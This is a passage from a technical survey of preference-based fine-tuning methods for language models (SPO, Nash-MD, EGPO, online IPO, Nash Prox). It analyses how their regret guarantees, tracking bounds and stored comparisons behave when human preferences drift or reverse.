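The policy gives response a more than 99 per cent of the time as long as the logarithm exceeds ln 99, or about 4.595. After the reversal, the policy keeps giving a at that rate for 455 of the 500 rounds, even though everyone now likes a less than the other response.

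Yet the regret is tiny. Always giving a would have gained a total margin of about 7.2 over the policy in the first half, mostly in the early rounds while the policy was still learning, but would have lost almost all of that gain near the end, when the policy began to give b again. Always giving b would have lost nearly every comparison in the first half and won nearly every one in the second. Over the 1,000 rounds, each of these fixed policies finishes ahead by a total margin of 0.5, which is a win rate of 50.03 per cent. The regret is low because no fixed policy does well when preferences reverse, which makes the best fixed policy a poor benchmark. A policy that switched from a to b at the reversal would have won 75 per cent of the time. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) makes the general point that regret against a fixed choice is meaningful only where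 one choice performs well throughout.

A different step size would not remove the delay. The policy needs as many rounds to unlearn a preference as it spent learning it, so with any step size, a stays more likely than b for all 500 rounds after the reversal. A smaller step makes the policy less extreme during those rounds, but it also slows learning at the start. At a step size of 0.01, the probability of a stays above 99 per cent for only about 40 rounds after the reversal.

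Real training could recover even more slowly, because a judge can compare only responses that the policy produces. At the moment of the reversal, b's probability is about 2 in 10²², so the policy would almost certainly never produce b for the judge to prefer. Swamy and colleagues give a version of SPO for learners that see only one comparison per round, and it occasionally picks an option uniformly at random. That would bring b back in this example, but a language model that picked uniformly among all possible strings would almost always produce gibberish.

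### What happens to the average policy

The second step of the proof fails when preferences change. It replaces the average of q's margins against p₁, …, p_T with a single margin against their mixture, which is valid only if every margin uses the same M. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) also states the standard link between regret and average strategies for one payoff matrix used in every round.

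The error can be large. Suppose everyone in the example goes on preferring b for another 1,000 rounds. Over all 2,000 rounds, people prefer b to a 75 per cent of the time, so b wins under the time-averaged preferences. But the policy gives a for roughly the first 1,000 rounds and b for the next 1,000, so the average policy gives each about half the time. Under the time-averaged preferences, the average policy beats b only about 38 per cent of the time. The surviving inequality still holds comfortably, because always giving b would have beaten the actual sequence only 50.2 per cent of the time.

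The two figures differ because the sequence gets credit for giving *a* while people preferred *a*. Averaging the policies and the preferences separately discards which policy was paired with which preferences. The difference is the covariance over time between the preferences and the policy.

Part of the guarantee for the average policy can still be recovered. Choose any fixed preference function R, and let D be the mean over all rounds of the largest difference between an entry of P_t and the corresponding entry of R. If we judge round t by R instead of P_t, q's win rate against p_t changes by at most the largest difference in that round. Averaging over the rounds and applying the surviving inequality gives, for every policy q,

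R(p̄ ≻ q) ≥ 1/2 − Reg(T)/(2T) − D.

When R is the time average of the P_t, D is the mean distance between P_t and R over all rounds. In the 2,000-round example, D is 0.375, so the bound guarantees a win rate of about 12 per cent, well below the actual win rate of 38 per cent. In the original 1,000 rounds, D is 0.5, so the bound gives no guarantee.

The bound is more useful for slow drift. If every entry of P moves steadily by half a percentage point a month for a year, its mean distance from the year's average is 1.5 points. The average policy then wins at least 48.5 per cent of the time under the year's average preferences, less the regret term. A developer who cares about preferences at the end of the year can set R to those instead. The mean distance is then three points, so the guarantee is 47 per cent, less the same regret term. The formula also covers a judge whose errors vary during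 training while people's preferences stay fixed. In that case, R is what people prefer and D is the judge's mean error.

But D can greatly overstate the harm from random variation. Suppose one randomly chosen person answers in each round, and people are split evenly between a and b. Each answer is a complete win for one side, so D is 0.5 when R is the even split. The answers are independent of the policy, though, so the covariance tends to zero as the rounds accumulate. Dudík and colleagues claim that the average policy is an approximate winner under independent draws like these. Averaging fails when the policy and the preferences move together, as they do when the policy learns one set of preferences and then has to learn another.

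The policy and the preferences can vary together even when the winner never changes. Suppose three responses beat each other in a cycle, with majorities that are all 90–10 in some rounds and all 55–45 in others. The winner is always an equal mix of the three. The inequality that still holds then shows that the average policy approaches this winner if each round is weighted by the size of its majorities. The plain average may not, because the majorities may be large each time the policy favours one particular response. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that, in games whose payoffs repeat on a regular schedule, the players' average strategies can similarly fail to converge to an equilibrium that never changes. With two players, their average payoffs still converge to the average of the equilibrium payoffs.

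*Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (Rivera Cardoso, Abernethy and colleagues, 2019) proves that no algorithm can guarantee, for every sequence of payoffs, both low regret for each player and a total payoff close to the equilibrium value of the game formed by adding up all the rounds. This conflict does not arise in self-play on preferences. A policy ties with itself in every round, and a sum of antisymmetric margin functions is antisymmetric, so the actual payoff and the equilibrium value are both zero. But any policy ties with itself, so matching the equilibrium value is no evidence that training has found a good policy.

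The version of SPO that Swamy and colleagues recommend for practical use returns whichever policy from the run scores best on validation data, rather than the average policy or the last one. When preferences change, the choice depends on when people supplied those data. In the 1,000-round example, validation against the preferences of the second half would select the policy from round 1, because it gives b half the time, more often than any later policy.

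## Nash-MD: following a moving equilibrium with the latest policy

SPO's guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies seen in training. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that when each policy is a large language model, storing and running all of them takes too much memory and time. When preferences drift, the mixture also keeps using policies trained on preferences that people no longer hold.

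Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed for the preference game, has a guarantee for the last iterate, which is the policy at the end of training. The guarantee depends on the penalty for leaving the reference policy. This penalty also reduces the influence of old comparisons over time, which helps the policy follow changing preferences.

### One step of the algorithm

MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods in which each update raises the expected payoff while keeping the new policy close to a starting point. A step of Nash-MD first blends the current policy π_t with the reference policy μ:

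π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ)·μ(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size and τ the strength of the penalty. This is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. With η = τ = 0.1, the current policy has a weight of 0.99 in that average and the reference policy 0.01.

The mixture then serves as both the opponent and the starting point:

π_{t+1} = argmax_π [η·P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π, π_t^μ)].

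This problem has an exact solution, which is easiest to read in logarithms:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ)·log π_t(y) + ητ·log μ(y) + η·P(y ≻ π_t^μ) + c.

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each step shrinks what the policy has already learned, pulls the policy slightly towards the reference policy, and adds the latest win rates.

Ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game differs from Nash-MD only in using π_t as the opponent instead of the mixture. Munos and colleagues changed the opponent because the policies from the usual no-regret methods can circle the equilibrium without settling on it, as the robot's finishing positions did under SPO.

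### Where the proof uses the preferences

Let π* be the regularised equilibrium. Theorem 1 of Munos and colleagues states that every step satisfies

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

If the step size shrinks according to η_t = 2/(τ(t+2)), it follows that

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1)).

The reference policy is a useful baseline for judging this rate. Its divergence from the equilibrium is at most 1/(2τ), because the equilibrium policy's penalty cannot exceed the amount by which its win rate against the reference policy exceeds 1/2, and that amount is at most 1/2. At τ = 0.1 the limit is 5, and the theorem guarantees a smaller divergence after 160 steps. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used to train a summarisation model, this takes about 2,000 steps.

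The proof of the one-step inequality has three parts. The first concerns only the geometry of the mixture. For any policy π,

KL(π, π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π, π_t) + ητ·[KL(π, μ) − KL(π_t^μ, μ)].

The second is a standard property of mirror descent:

KL(π, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π, π_t^μ) + η·[1/2 − P(π ≻ π_t^μ)] + 2η².

The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself, which comes from antisymmetry. For the last part, set π = π* and combine the two inequalities. Apart from the terms in the theorem, what remains is η times

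1/2 − [P(π* ≻ π_t^μ) − τ·KL(π*, μ) + τ·KL(π_t^μ, μ)].

The term in square brackets is the payoff of π* against the mixture in the penalised game. An equilibrium policy receives at least 1/2 against any opponent, so the whole expression is at most zero and can be dropped.

This argument uses only the preference function from step t. If preferences change, the inequality still holds at every step, with P_t and its equilibrium π*_t replacing P and π*. So each step still moves the policy towards the current equilibrium, up to the error 2η², whatever the preferences were before.

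Munos and colleagues obtain the final rate by applying the inequality repeatedly, using the divergence at the end of one step as the starting divergence for the next. This works only if both divergences are measured from the same π*. When preferences change, step t brings the policy closer to π*_t, but the next step starts with the policy's divergence from π*_{t+1}, which may be larger.

### How the penalty makes old comparisons fade

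Suppose that training starts at the reference policy and uses a constant step size. Applying the logarithmic update T times gives

log(π_T(y)/μ(y)) = η·Σ (1 − ητ)^(T−1−t)·P_t(y ≻ π_t^μ) + constant,

where the sum runs over the steps t = 0 to T − 1. The influence of each step's win rates shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ with every later step. In multiplicative weights, the rule behind SPO, the factor is 1, so a comparison from the first round counts as much as one from the last.

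The reversal example shows the difference. Everyone prefers response a to response b for 500 steps and then prefers b to a. Take τ = η = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response half the time. Nash-MD uses win rates instead of margins, and a's win rate exceeds b's by 1/2 against any opponent. The logarithm of the ratio of a's probability to b's, written L, therefore follows

L_{t+1} = 0.99·L_t + 0.05

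before the reversal, and the same rule with −0.05 after it. L rises towards 5 and reaches 4.97 by step 500, when the policy gives a 99.3 per cent of the time. After the reversal L heads for −5. It crosses zero, which means even odds, about 69 steps later, and b's probability passes 99 per cent after 319 steps.

The penalty also keeps b from becoming too rare to compare. At the reversal, the policy still produces b about once in 145 responses, whereas under multiplicative weights b had almost disappeared. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) analyses similar methods in online learning, which follow a changing best option by sharing some probability among all the options.

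The theorem's shrinking steps remove much of this advantage. Under that schedule, ητ equals 2/(t+2), so the influence of old preferences fades more and more slowly. The weight on step t's preferences is proportional to t + 1, and the policy returns to even odds only when the steps since the reversal have as much total weight as the steps before it. If the reversal comes at step N, this happens at about step 1.41N for any penalty strength τ, because τ cancels out of the calculation.

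| Method | Steps back to even odds, reversal at step 500 | Steps back to even odds, reversal at step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative weights | 500 | 5,000 |
| Nash-MD, the theorem's shrinking steps | about 207 | about 2,070 |
| Nash-MD, constant steps with τ = η = 0.1 | about 69 | about 69 |

*Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (2018) states the general requirement that step sizes shrink slowly enough to keep up with changing payoffs but fast enough to average out noise. It also discusses the alternative of restarting the algorithm at regular intervals and keeping the step size constant in between. Restarting the theorem's schedule would discard the current policy completely, because its first step has ητ = 1. In the reversal example, a restart at the right moment would reach the new equilibrium in one step, but the reversal would have to be detected first.

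Nash-MD reduces the influence of earlier updates by pulling the policy towards the reference policy, which may itself reflect outdated preferences. If the reference policy gives response a 90 per cent of the time, the number of constant-size steps needed to return to even odds rises from 69 to about 127. If only 70 per cent of people come to prefer b, with the same reference policy, the policy never returns to even odds, because the new equilibrium still gives response a more than half the time.

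### A bound for gradual drift

A reversal is an extreme case. When preferences drift gradually, the question is how far the latest policy falls behind the current equilibrium. In *Tracking solutions of time-varying variational inequalities*, Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2024) study a general version of this question. They show that if every step reduces the distance to the current solution by a fixed factor, the total squared tracking error is at most a constant times the total squared movement of the solution, plus a term for the starting error. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to Nash-MD, because it measures distance with a norm and allows no leftover error such as 2η². A similar bound, derived here, follows from the one-step inequality and the earlier result that the equilibrium moves by at most δ/τ.

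Suppose that no entry of P changes by more than Δ in one step, that the step size is constant with ητ at most 1, and that training starts at μ. Let K_t = KL(π*_t, π_t) be the policy's divergence from the equilibrium of the moment. The one-step inequality gives

KL(π*_t, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·K_t + 2η².

The next step needs the divergence from π*_{t+1} instead. Replacing one equilibrium by the other adds at most

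Σ [π*_{t+1}(y) − π*_t(y)]·log(π*_{t+1}(y)/π_{t+1}(y)).

This sum is no larger than half the total absolute change in the equilibrium multiplied by the spread of the logarithm, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. The total change is at most Δ/τ. For the spread, the equilibrium condition implies that log(π*_{t+1}/μ) varies by at most 1/τ across responses. The formula for T steps gives the same limit for log(π_{t+1}/μ), because its weights add up to less than 1/τ and win rates lie between 0 and 1. The spread is therefore at most 2/τ, and the extra divergence at most Δ/τ². Hence

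K_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ)·K_t + 2η² + Δ/τ².

Applying this repeatedly gives the tracking bound:

K_T ≤ (1 − ητ)^T·K_0 + 2η/τ + Δ/(ητ³).

The first term is the starting error, which decays. The second is the error that a constant step size can leave even when preferences are fixed, and the third is the error from preference drift. If preferences stop changing, the third term decays at the same rate as the first.

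With only two responses, the lag can be computed exactly. When P(a ≻ b) changes by Δ at every step, the policy settles into giving a and b in the proportions that were right about 1/(ητ) steps earlier. Its log-ratio L is then off by Δ/(ητ²). The resulting divergence is at most one-eighth of the square of this error, which is well within the bound.

### Choosing a step size

A larger step increases the second term of the bound and reduces the third. The two balance at

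η = √(Δ/2)/τ,

where together they come to 2√(2Δ)/τ². At this step size the fraction forgotten per step, ητ, equals √(Δ/2) and so depends only on the speed of drift. A developer who doesn't know that speed has some room for error. Using a step ten times too large or too small makes the sum of the two terms about five times as large.

Suppose preferences drift by one percentage point over 10,000 steps, so that Δ is one in a million.

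| Penalty strength τ | Best step size | Bound on divergence once the starting error has faded | Largest possible divergence for the untrained reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.28 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 28 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 2,800 | 500 |

At τ = 0.001 the bound is useless, because a model that never trained would satisfy a stricter one. In general, the tracking bound is tighter than the reference policy's limit only if Δ is below τ²/32. A small τ increases the drift term, Δ/(ητ³), in three ways, each accounting for one power of τ. The equilibrium moves further for a given change in preferences, the policy's log-probabilities can be further from the equilibrium's, and the policy forgets more slowly.

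Even a bound of 0.28 allows large losses in win rate. By Pinsker's inequality, the policy's probabilities could change by a total of 0.75 in absolute terms, which could lower its win rate against some rival by up to 38 percentage points. The two-response game suggests that the error can be much smaller. At the same drift, penalty and step size, the policy trails the equilibrium by about 1,400 steps, but its probabilities are wrong by at most 0.35 of a percentage point, and the actual divergence is more than ten thousand times smaller than the bound. This is close to the best case, because preferences between two responses cannot form a cycle and the calculation uses exact win rates.

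Sampling noise is another reason to keep steps small. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, study the simpler problem of following the minimum of a changing convex function using noisy gradients. Their bound on the squared distance to the minimum has a noise term proportional to the step size and a drift term inversely proportional to the square of the step size. When drift is slow relative to noise, the best constant step is proportional to the 2/3 power of the drift speed. They reach the error level of that step faster by starting with a larger step and repeatedly moving it halfway towards the best value. The squared drift term matches the lag in the two-response game, so the linear dependence on Δ in the Nash-MD bound may be a weakness of the derivation.

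A developer could also avoid a small τ, but a large τ has its own drawback. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and Du, 2025) points out that methods relying on the penalty are unavoidably biased if the real target is the unpenalised game. It proves that a form of multiplicative weights can reach the von Neumann winner with its latest policy and no penalty, provided that some winner gives every response a positive probability. That condition excludes games with a Condorcet winner, and the proof assumes fixed preferences. Removing the penalty also removes the factor that makes old comparisons fade. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that even for a fixed unpenalised game, the best known bounds on the distance to equilibrium involve constants that can be arbitrarily large.

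### The error that constant steps leave

The term 2η/τ remains even when Δ is zero. Zhou and colleagues saw the corresponding error in simulations with fixed preferences, where Nash-MD approached the equilibrium quickly, then levelled off before reaching it.

The update rule explains why. If training with a constant step size converges, the mixture π_t^μ converges to the exact equilibrium for a slightly stronger penalty, τ/(1 − ητ). This is because substituting the update into the definition of the mixture shows that the mixture follows ordinary mirror descent for that penalty. The latest policy is then the best reply to that mixture, which generally differs from the equilibrium for τ. At τ = η = 0.1, the penalty is effectively 1 per cent stronger, so the error can be much smaller than the bound of 2 suggests. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement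 Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* that a closely related method, magnetic mirror descent, converges to the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate in two-player zero-sum games.

Zhou and colleagues remove the error by computing each update twice. Their method, EGPO, takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and uses them to take the real step from the original policy. With exact win rates, each step reduces the divergence from the equilibrium by the factor 1 − ητ and adds no error term. If preferences stay fixed during both halves of a step, the derivation for drift then gives a bound of Δ/(ητ³), without the 2η/τ term.

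However, their theorem limits the step size to 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.1 and Δ at one in a million, the resulting bound is better than Nash-MD's best bound only for up to about 140 possible responses, and a language model has vastly more. Koriyama and Liang also prove last-iterate convergence for a mirror-descent method, but the step size for their fastest rate depends on a quantity computed from the preference function. A developer might have to keep re-estimating that quantity as preferences drift.

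### From exact updates to neural networks

All these results assume that each response has its own adjustable probability and that every response's win rate against the mixture is known. Neither is true of a language model, so Munos and colleagues trained theirs with a gradient method called Nash-MD-PG. It takes one gradient step instead of fully solving each update, uses a mixing weight chosen separately from η and τ, and builds the mixture one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution over whole responses from the one in the theory.

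These changes affect how quickly the model forgets. A policy gradient weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so the policy learns slowly about responses that have become rare. If a policy has one adjustable score for each of the two responses in the reversal example and has settled at L = 5 with τ = η = 0.1, it takes about 900 steps to return to even odds by following the expected gradient of Nash-MD-PG, compared with 69 for the exact update. The gradient still pulls the policy towards the reference policy, but this pull is weakest when the policy is most one-sided.

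In simulations with fixed preferences, Zhou and colleagues found that Nash-MD-PG converged only when the penalty was strong. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using another model as the fixed judge. In that experiment, a version of Nash-MD closer to the original update beat the reference policy about 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent for Nash-MD-PG.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study last-iterate convergence when a policy's probabilities depend on shared parameters. For a simple self-play gradient method, they prove convergence only when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to changes in its parameters. They attribute this condition to the moving opponent, because every update changes the policy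 that the next update has to beat, even if people's preferences stay the same. Adding a second penalty, which keeps each new policy close to a recent one, lets them drop the condition. This steadies training when preferences are fixed, but if they drift, the recent policy may reflect outdated preferences.

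## Online IPO: fresh comparisons, stored comparisons and the target they define

The tracking bound for Nash-MD assumes that every update uses win rates under current preferences. But comparisons are expensive, so a developer may want to train on each one more than once. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes this easy because it works directly on recorded comparisons. IPO has the same target as self-play in the penalised game if people compare new responses from the current policy at every step. If the developer reuses old comparisons, the target depends on when people made them and which policies wrote the responses.

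### A regression on comparison outcomes

Let f(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)), the amount by which training has raised a response's log-probability above its value under the reference policy. When someone prefers y to y', the IPO loss for that comparison is

[f(y) − f(y') − 1/(2τ)]².

Minimising it pushes the difference f(y) − f(y') towards 1/(2τ). If y' had won, the same formula would push the difference towards −1/(2τ). IPO is therefore a least-squares regression in which each comparison supplies one of these two values. A least-squares fit approaches the mean of the values it sees, which here is

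[P(y ≻ y') − 1/2]/τ.

For example, if 70 per cent of people prefer y to y' and τ is 0.1, each comparison gives either 5 or −5, and the mean is 2. If these are the only two responses, the difference at the regularised equilibrium is also 2.

With three or more responses the regression may not be able to match every pair. Since f assigns one number to each response, its differences cannot form a cycle, and the best fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs appear most often in the data. Suppose that one fixed policy, ρ, wrote both responses in every comparison. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives, for each response y that ρ can produce,

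Σ ρ(y')·[f(y) − f(y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ] = 0,

where the sum runs over y'. The terms in f(y') add up to the same constant for every y, so

π(y) ∝ μ(y)·exp(P(y ≻ ρ)/τ).

This is the best reply to ρ in the penalised game. The loss does not constrain responses that ρ never produces, and Calandriello and colleagues warn that offline training can therefore settle on bad responses outside the data while its measured loss stays low.

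### A fixed opponent or the policy itself

Offline IPO trains on a fixed dataset, so its opponent is the policy that generated that dataset. A good reply to one opponent can be a poor policy in general. For example, suppose y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a three-way cycle in which y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each with probability 2/3, and the dataset's policy gave y₁ half the time and the other two a quarter each. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.01, offline IPO gives y₃ about 98 per cent of the time. The resulting policy beats the dataset's policy 54 per cent of the time but loses to a policy that always gives y₂ about 66 per cent of the time. The regularised equilibrium is an equal mix of all three.

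Online IPO replaces ρ with the current policy. At every step, the policy writes two responses, a judge compares them, and the policy takes a gradient step on the same squared loss. The gradient treats the two responses as fixed, even though the policy wrote them. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the policy write some bad responses, so that pairs have a predictable winner.

The policy stops changing when it is the best reply to itself, the condition that defines the regularised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play in the penalised game. This result is specific to IPO's squared loss and does not hold for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method with a similar loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model. With two responses, the equilibrium is a stationary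 point of online DPO only when people are evenly split between them.

Calandriello and colleagues used each method to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise articles, with a preference model fitted to about 93,000 comparisons judging the summaries during training. They then used another language model, PaLM 2, to compare the methods' summaries. It preferred online IPO's to those of Nash-MD-PG 62 per cent of the time, to online DPO's 61 per cent, and to those of a standard reward-based method 79 per cent. The researchers interpret this as a sign that online IPO is closer to the equilibrium. The evidence is weak, because an equilibrium policy has to hold up against every rival, not just five trained ones, and PaLM 2's preferences may differ from those of the preference model used in training.

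The same paper introduces IPO-MD, which draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, as Nash-MD does for its opponent. If β is the reference policy's weight in the mixture, β = 0 gives online IPO and β = 1 gives the best reply to the reference policy. For values in between, IPO-MD has the same fixed point as Nash-MD-PG, but its updates differ because it weights each response by its probability under the mixture, not under the current policy. This could help after preferences reverse. If the current policy gives one of two responses only 0.7 per cent of the time and the reference policy gives each half the time, a mixture with β = 0.25 gives the neglected response 2.3 per cent of the time, so it reaches the judge more than three times as often. In the summarisation test, PaLM 2 preferred online IPO to IPO-MD 51.5 per cent of the time, a difference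 within the variation between runs.

### When the latest policy converges

Even if training would stop at the equilibrium, it may never get there. Tiapkin and colleagues show that online IPO's gradients from individual comparisons match those of their self-play method, apart from a constant factor and a cap on extreme values. Their convergence theorem for the latest policy therefore applies to a capped form of online IPO, including when responses share parameters. The theorem measures convergence by the largest amount by which any rival's payoff in the penalised game exceeds 1/2, which is zero at the equilibrium.

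The theorem's requirement of a strong enough penalty takes the form

τ·m ≥ G².

G limits how far the policy's probabilities can move for a given change in its parameters. The constant m ensures that the gradient stays large while some rival can still beat the policy by a wide margin. If the condition holds and the gradients are exact, the gap shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step. With sampled comparisons, the gap shrinks roughly as 1/t after t steps, down to a limit set by errors in the gradients and by what the network can represent. This guarantee holds with any chosen probability below 1.

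The condition can be very strict. For a policy with one adjustable score per response, two possible responses and a reference policy that chooses each equally often, the paper's constants give a minimum τ of about 7. At that strength, even if everyone prefers one response, the equilibrium policy chooses it only about 52 per cent of the time. Tiapkin and colleagues leave open whether the method needs the condition or only their proof does. In their rock–paper–scissors experiment with τ = 0.01, the gap sometimes widened during training even with exact gradients, so a proof that requires steady improvement cannot cover that case.

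The moving opponent also makes the noise in sampled comparisons more harmful than in ordinary optimisation. To compensate, the theorem uses batch sizes proportional to t and step sizes proportional to 1/t. If people supply comparisons at a steady rate, policy updates become smaller and less frequent over time. This reduces noise when preferences are fixed, but makes the policy progressively slower to respond when they drift.

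Tiapkin and colleagues remove this condition by adding a second penalty, and Nash Prox is the practical version of that penalty. It penalises departures from a target policy, whose parameters are a moving average of the current policy's past parameters. The penalty does not change the final equilibrium, because it is zero once the two policies agree. In the idealised version that the paper analyses, halving the gap takes about four times as many comparisons if each response has its own score, and about sixteen times as many for a broader class of policies that share parameters.

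In simulated games with 100 responses, Nash Prox came closer to the equilibrium than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. The paper also tested Nash Prox on Gemma 3 4B, a language model with four billion parameters, with a smaller judge model in training and a larger one in the final evaluation.

| Method | Win rate against online IPO | Win rate against online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 56.3% | 53.4% |
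| Online DPO | 52.8% | – |

Nash Prox's advantage over both methods is larger than the sampling error. But online DPO beat online IPO here and lost to it on summaries, so the ranking seems to depend on the task, the settings or the judge. The language-model comparison left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations were too slow.

All these tests used fixed preferences. If preferences drifted, the target policy would be out of date by a growing number of steps. Under the schedule that Tiapkin and colleagues used in the simulated games, the parameter average changes more slowly as training goes on, and the average age of the parameters in it is about 23 per cent of the steps completed. After 10,000 steps, the extra penalty would pull the policy towards parameters that are, on average, about 2,300 steps old.

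### What stored comparisons aim at

Online IPO discards its comparisons after use. Suppose a developer keeps them in a buffer and trains on old and new ones together. At step s, the policy π_s wrote both responses and people judged them by P_s. Let w_s be the share of the training sample that comes from step s. The following derivation, worked out here from the IPO loss, shows what the policy learns from this mixture.

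The pair (y, y') appears in the training sample with total weight

W(y, y') = Σ w_s·π_s(y)·π_s(y'),

where the sum runs over the stored steps. Its average label is

P̄(y ≻ y') = Σ w_s·π_s(y)·π_s(y')·P_s(y ≻ y') / W(y, y').

Apart from a constant that no policy can change, the expected loss is

Σ Σ W(y, y')·[f(y) − f(y') − (P̄(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ]².

The regression therefore uses P̄ as if it were the preference function. P̄ is antisymmetric, because W gives the same weight to both orders of a pair, so it defines a preference game with its own regularised equilibrium. P̄ is a weighted average over time, in which a step gets more weight for a given pair if that step's policy often produced both responses.

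If all the stored policies are the same as the current one, the pair weights cancel. P̄ is then the age-weighted average Σ w_s·P_s, and IPO's fixed point is the regularised equilibrium of P̄. The fixed point is also the regularised equilibrium of P̄ whenever differences between scores can reproduce P̄ − 1/2 for every pair, which is always possible with two responses. Otherwise, the regression trades off errors between pairs, and old policies affect the result because they determined which pairs were compared. Offline IPO is the extreme case, in which every pair comes from an old policy.

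If the policy changes little while comparisons stay in the buffer, the age-weighted average is a reasonable approximation. Suppose no entry of P moves by more than one part in a million per step and the stored comparisons are 1,000 steps old on average. The averaged preferences are then within 0.001 of the current ones, so by the earlier bound of δ/τ, the two equilibria differ by at most 0.1 in total absolute probability at τ = 0.01. Larger changes can produce a target that matches nobody's preferences.

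### A tie that nobody ever held

Suppose that everyone prefers a to b in one period and b to a in the next. If the buffer holds equally many comparisons of a with b from each period, the average label is 1/2, as it would be if everyone were indifferent. The IPO loss is lowest when f(a) = f(b), so the policy goes back to the reference policy. In the second period, a policy that always gives b would beat the reference policy 75 per cent of the time if the reference policy gives each response half the time, and 95 per cent of the time if it gives a 90 per cent of the time.

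Even this tie requires the two periods to supply equal numbers of useful comparisons. Comparing two copies of the same response provides no information, and when a policy strongly favours response a, most sampled pairs are two copies of a. Suppose the policy gave each response half the time in the first period, and the buffer holds the same number of sampled pairs from each period, including pairs of identical responses. The table shows the results for different second-period policies, with an even reference policy and τ = 0.1.

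| How often the policy gave a in the second period | Share of a–b comparisons from the second period | Average preference for a | How often IPO's target policy gives a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 26% | 74% | 91% |
| 99% | 4% | 96% | 99% |

In the middle row, the policy already produces response a too often, and the stored comparisons push it slightly further towards a, although everyone now prefers b. The policy can recover once the old labels leave the buffer. A developer could also use the current judge to relabel the old pairs. That would completely correct the target when there are two responses, but when preferences form a cycle, the choice of pairs would still reflect the policies that generated them.

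Averaging can create a cycle that did not exist in any period. Suppose everyone ranks the responses as Ada does in the first period, as Ben does in the second and as Cleo does in the last. Each period has a Condorcet winner, but if every pair appears equally often in each period, the averaged preferences form the same cycle as a population split equally between the three rankings. With an even reference policy, the target is an equal mix of all three responses. Under the last period's preferences, Cleo's favourite, y₁, would beat that mix 83 per cent of the time.

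### Stale labels or noisy estimates

Using only the latest comparisons avoids stale labels but makes the estimate noisier. IPO is especially sensitive to this noise when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.01, the target difference between f(a) and f(b) for a 51–49 preference is 1, but each comparison gives a value of either 50 or −50. Reducing the standard error of the mean to 1 takes about 2,500 comparisons of the pair.

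The best number to keep depends on the speed of drift. Suppose P(a ≻ b) moves steadily by Δ between one comparison of the pair and the next, and a developer averages the latest n labels. The average lags behind the current preference by about nΔ/2. Its standard error is at most 1/(2√n), the value for an even split. The expected squared error is therefore about

n²Δ²/4 + 1/(4n),

which is smallest at n = (2Δ²)^(−1/3).

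| Comparisons in which preferences drift by one percentage point | Best number to keep | Error from stale labels | Standard error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 370 | 1.8 points | 2.6 points |
| 1,000 | about 1,700 | 0.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 10,000 | about 7,900 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Slowing the drift a hundredfold reduces both errors by a factor of less than five. Even in the last row, the combined error is typically about 0.7 of a percentage point. At τ = 0.01 and with an even reference policy, an error of that size is enough to make a policy that should give each response half the time give one of them about two-thirds of the time. At τ = 0.1, it would shift the policy by less than two percentage points.

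Choosing the step size in Online IPO involves the same choice, even though the method stores no comparisons, because smaller steps average over more past updates. The best n is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), which matches Cutler and colleagues' 2/3-power rule for the best constant step size.

For a language model, n cannot simply be the size of the buffer, because people rarely compare the same two responses twice. The model has to generalise from similar pairs. When it does so correctly, it needs fewer comparisons of each pair, and a developer can discard old labels sooner. But generalisation also extends the effect of stale labels to new responses that nobody has compared.

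## What can be tracked: results on changing games and changing comparisons

The delays and errors calculated so far apply to particular training methods. Researchers in online learning have asked more generally how closely any learner can track a game whose payoffs change. The answer depends on what the learner sees after each round, which may be the win rate of every possible response against the current policy or the outcome of a single comparison.

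### Three scores for a learner in a changing game

*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* studies two players who choose their policies each round before seeing that round's payoffs. The payoffs lie between −1 and 1, like the margins in a preference game. The paper evaluates the players' performance in three ways.

- Individual regret compares each player with the best single policy in hindsight, as the SPO guarantee does.
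- Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is the difference between the total payoff and the sum of the equilibrium values of all the rounds' games.
- The duality gap adds up, over all rounds, how much each player could have gained by switching to the best reply to the other's policy in that round.

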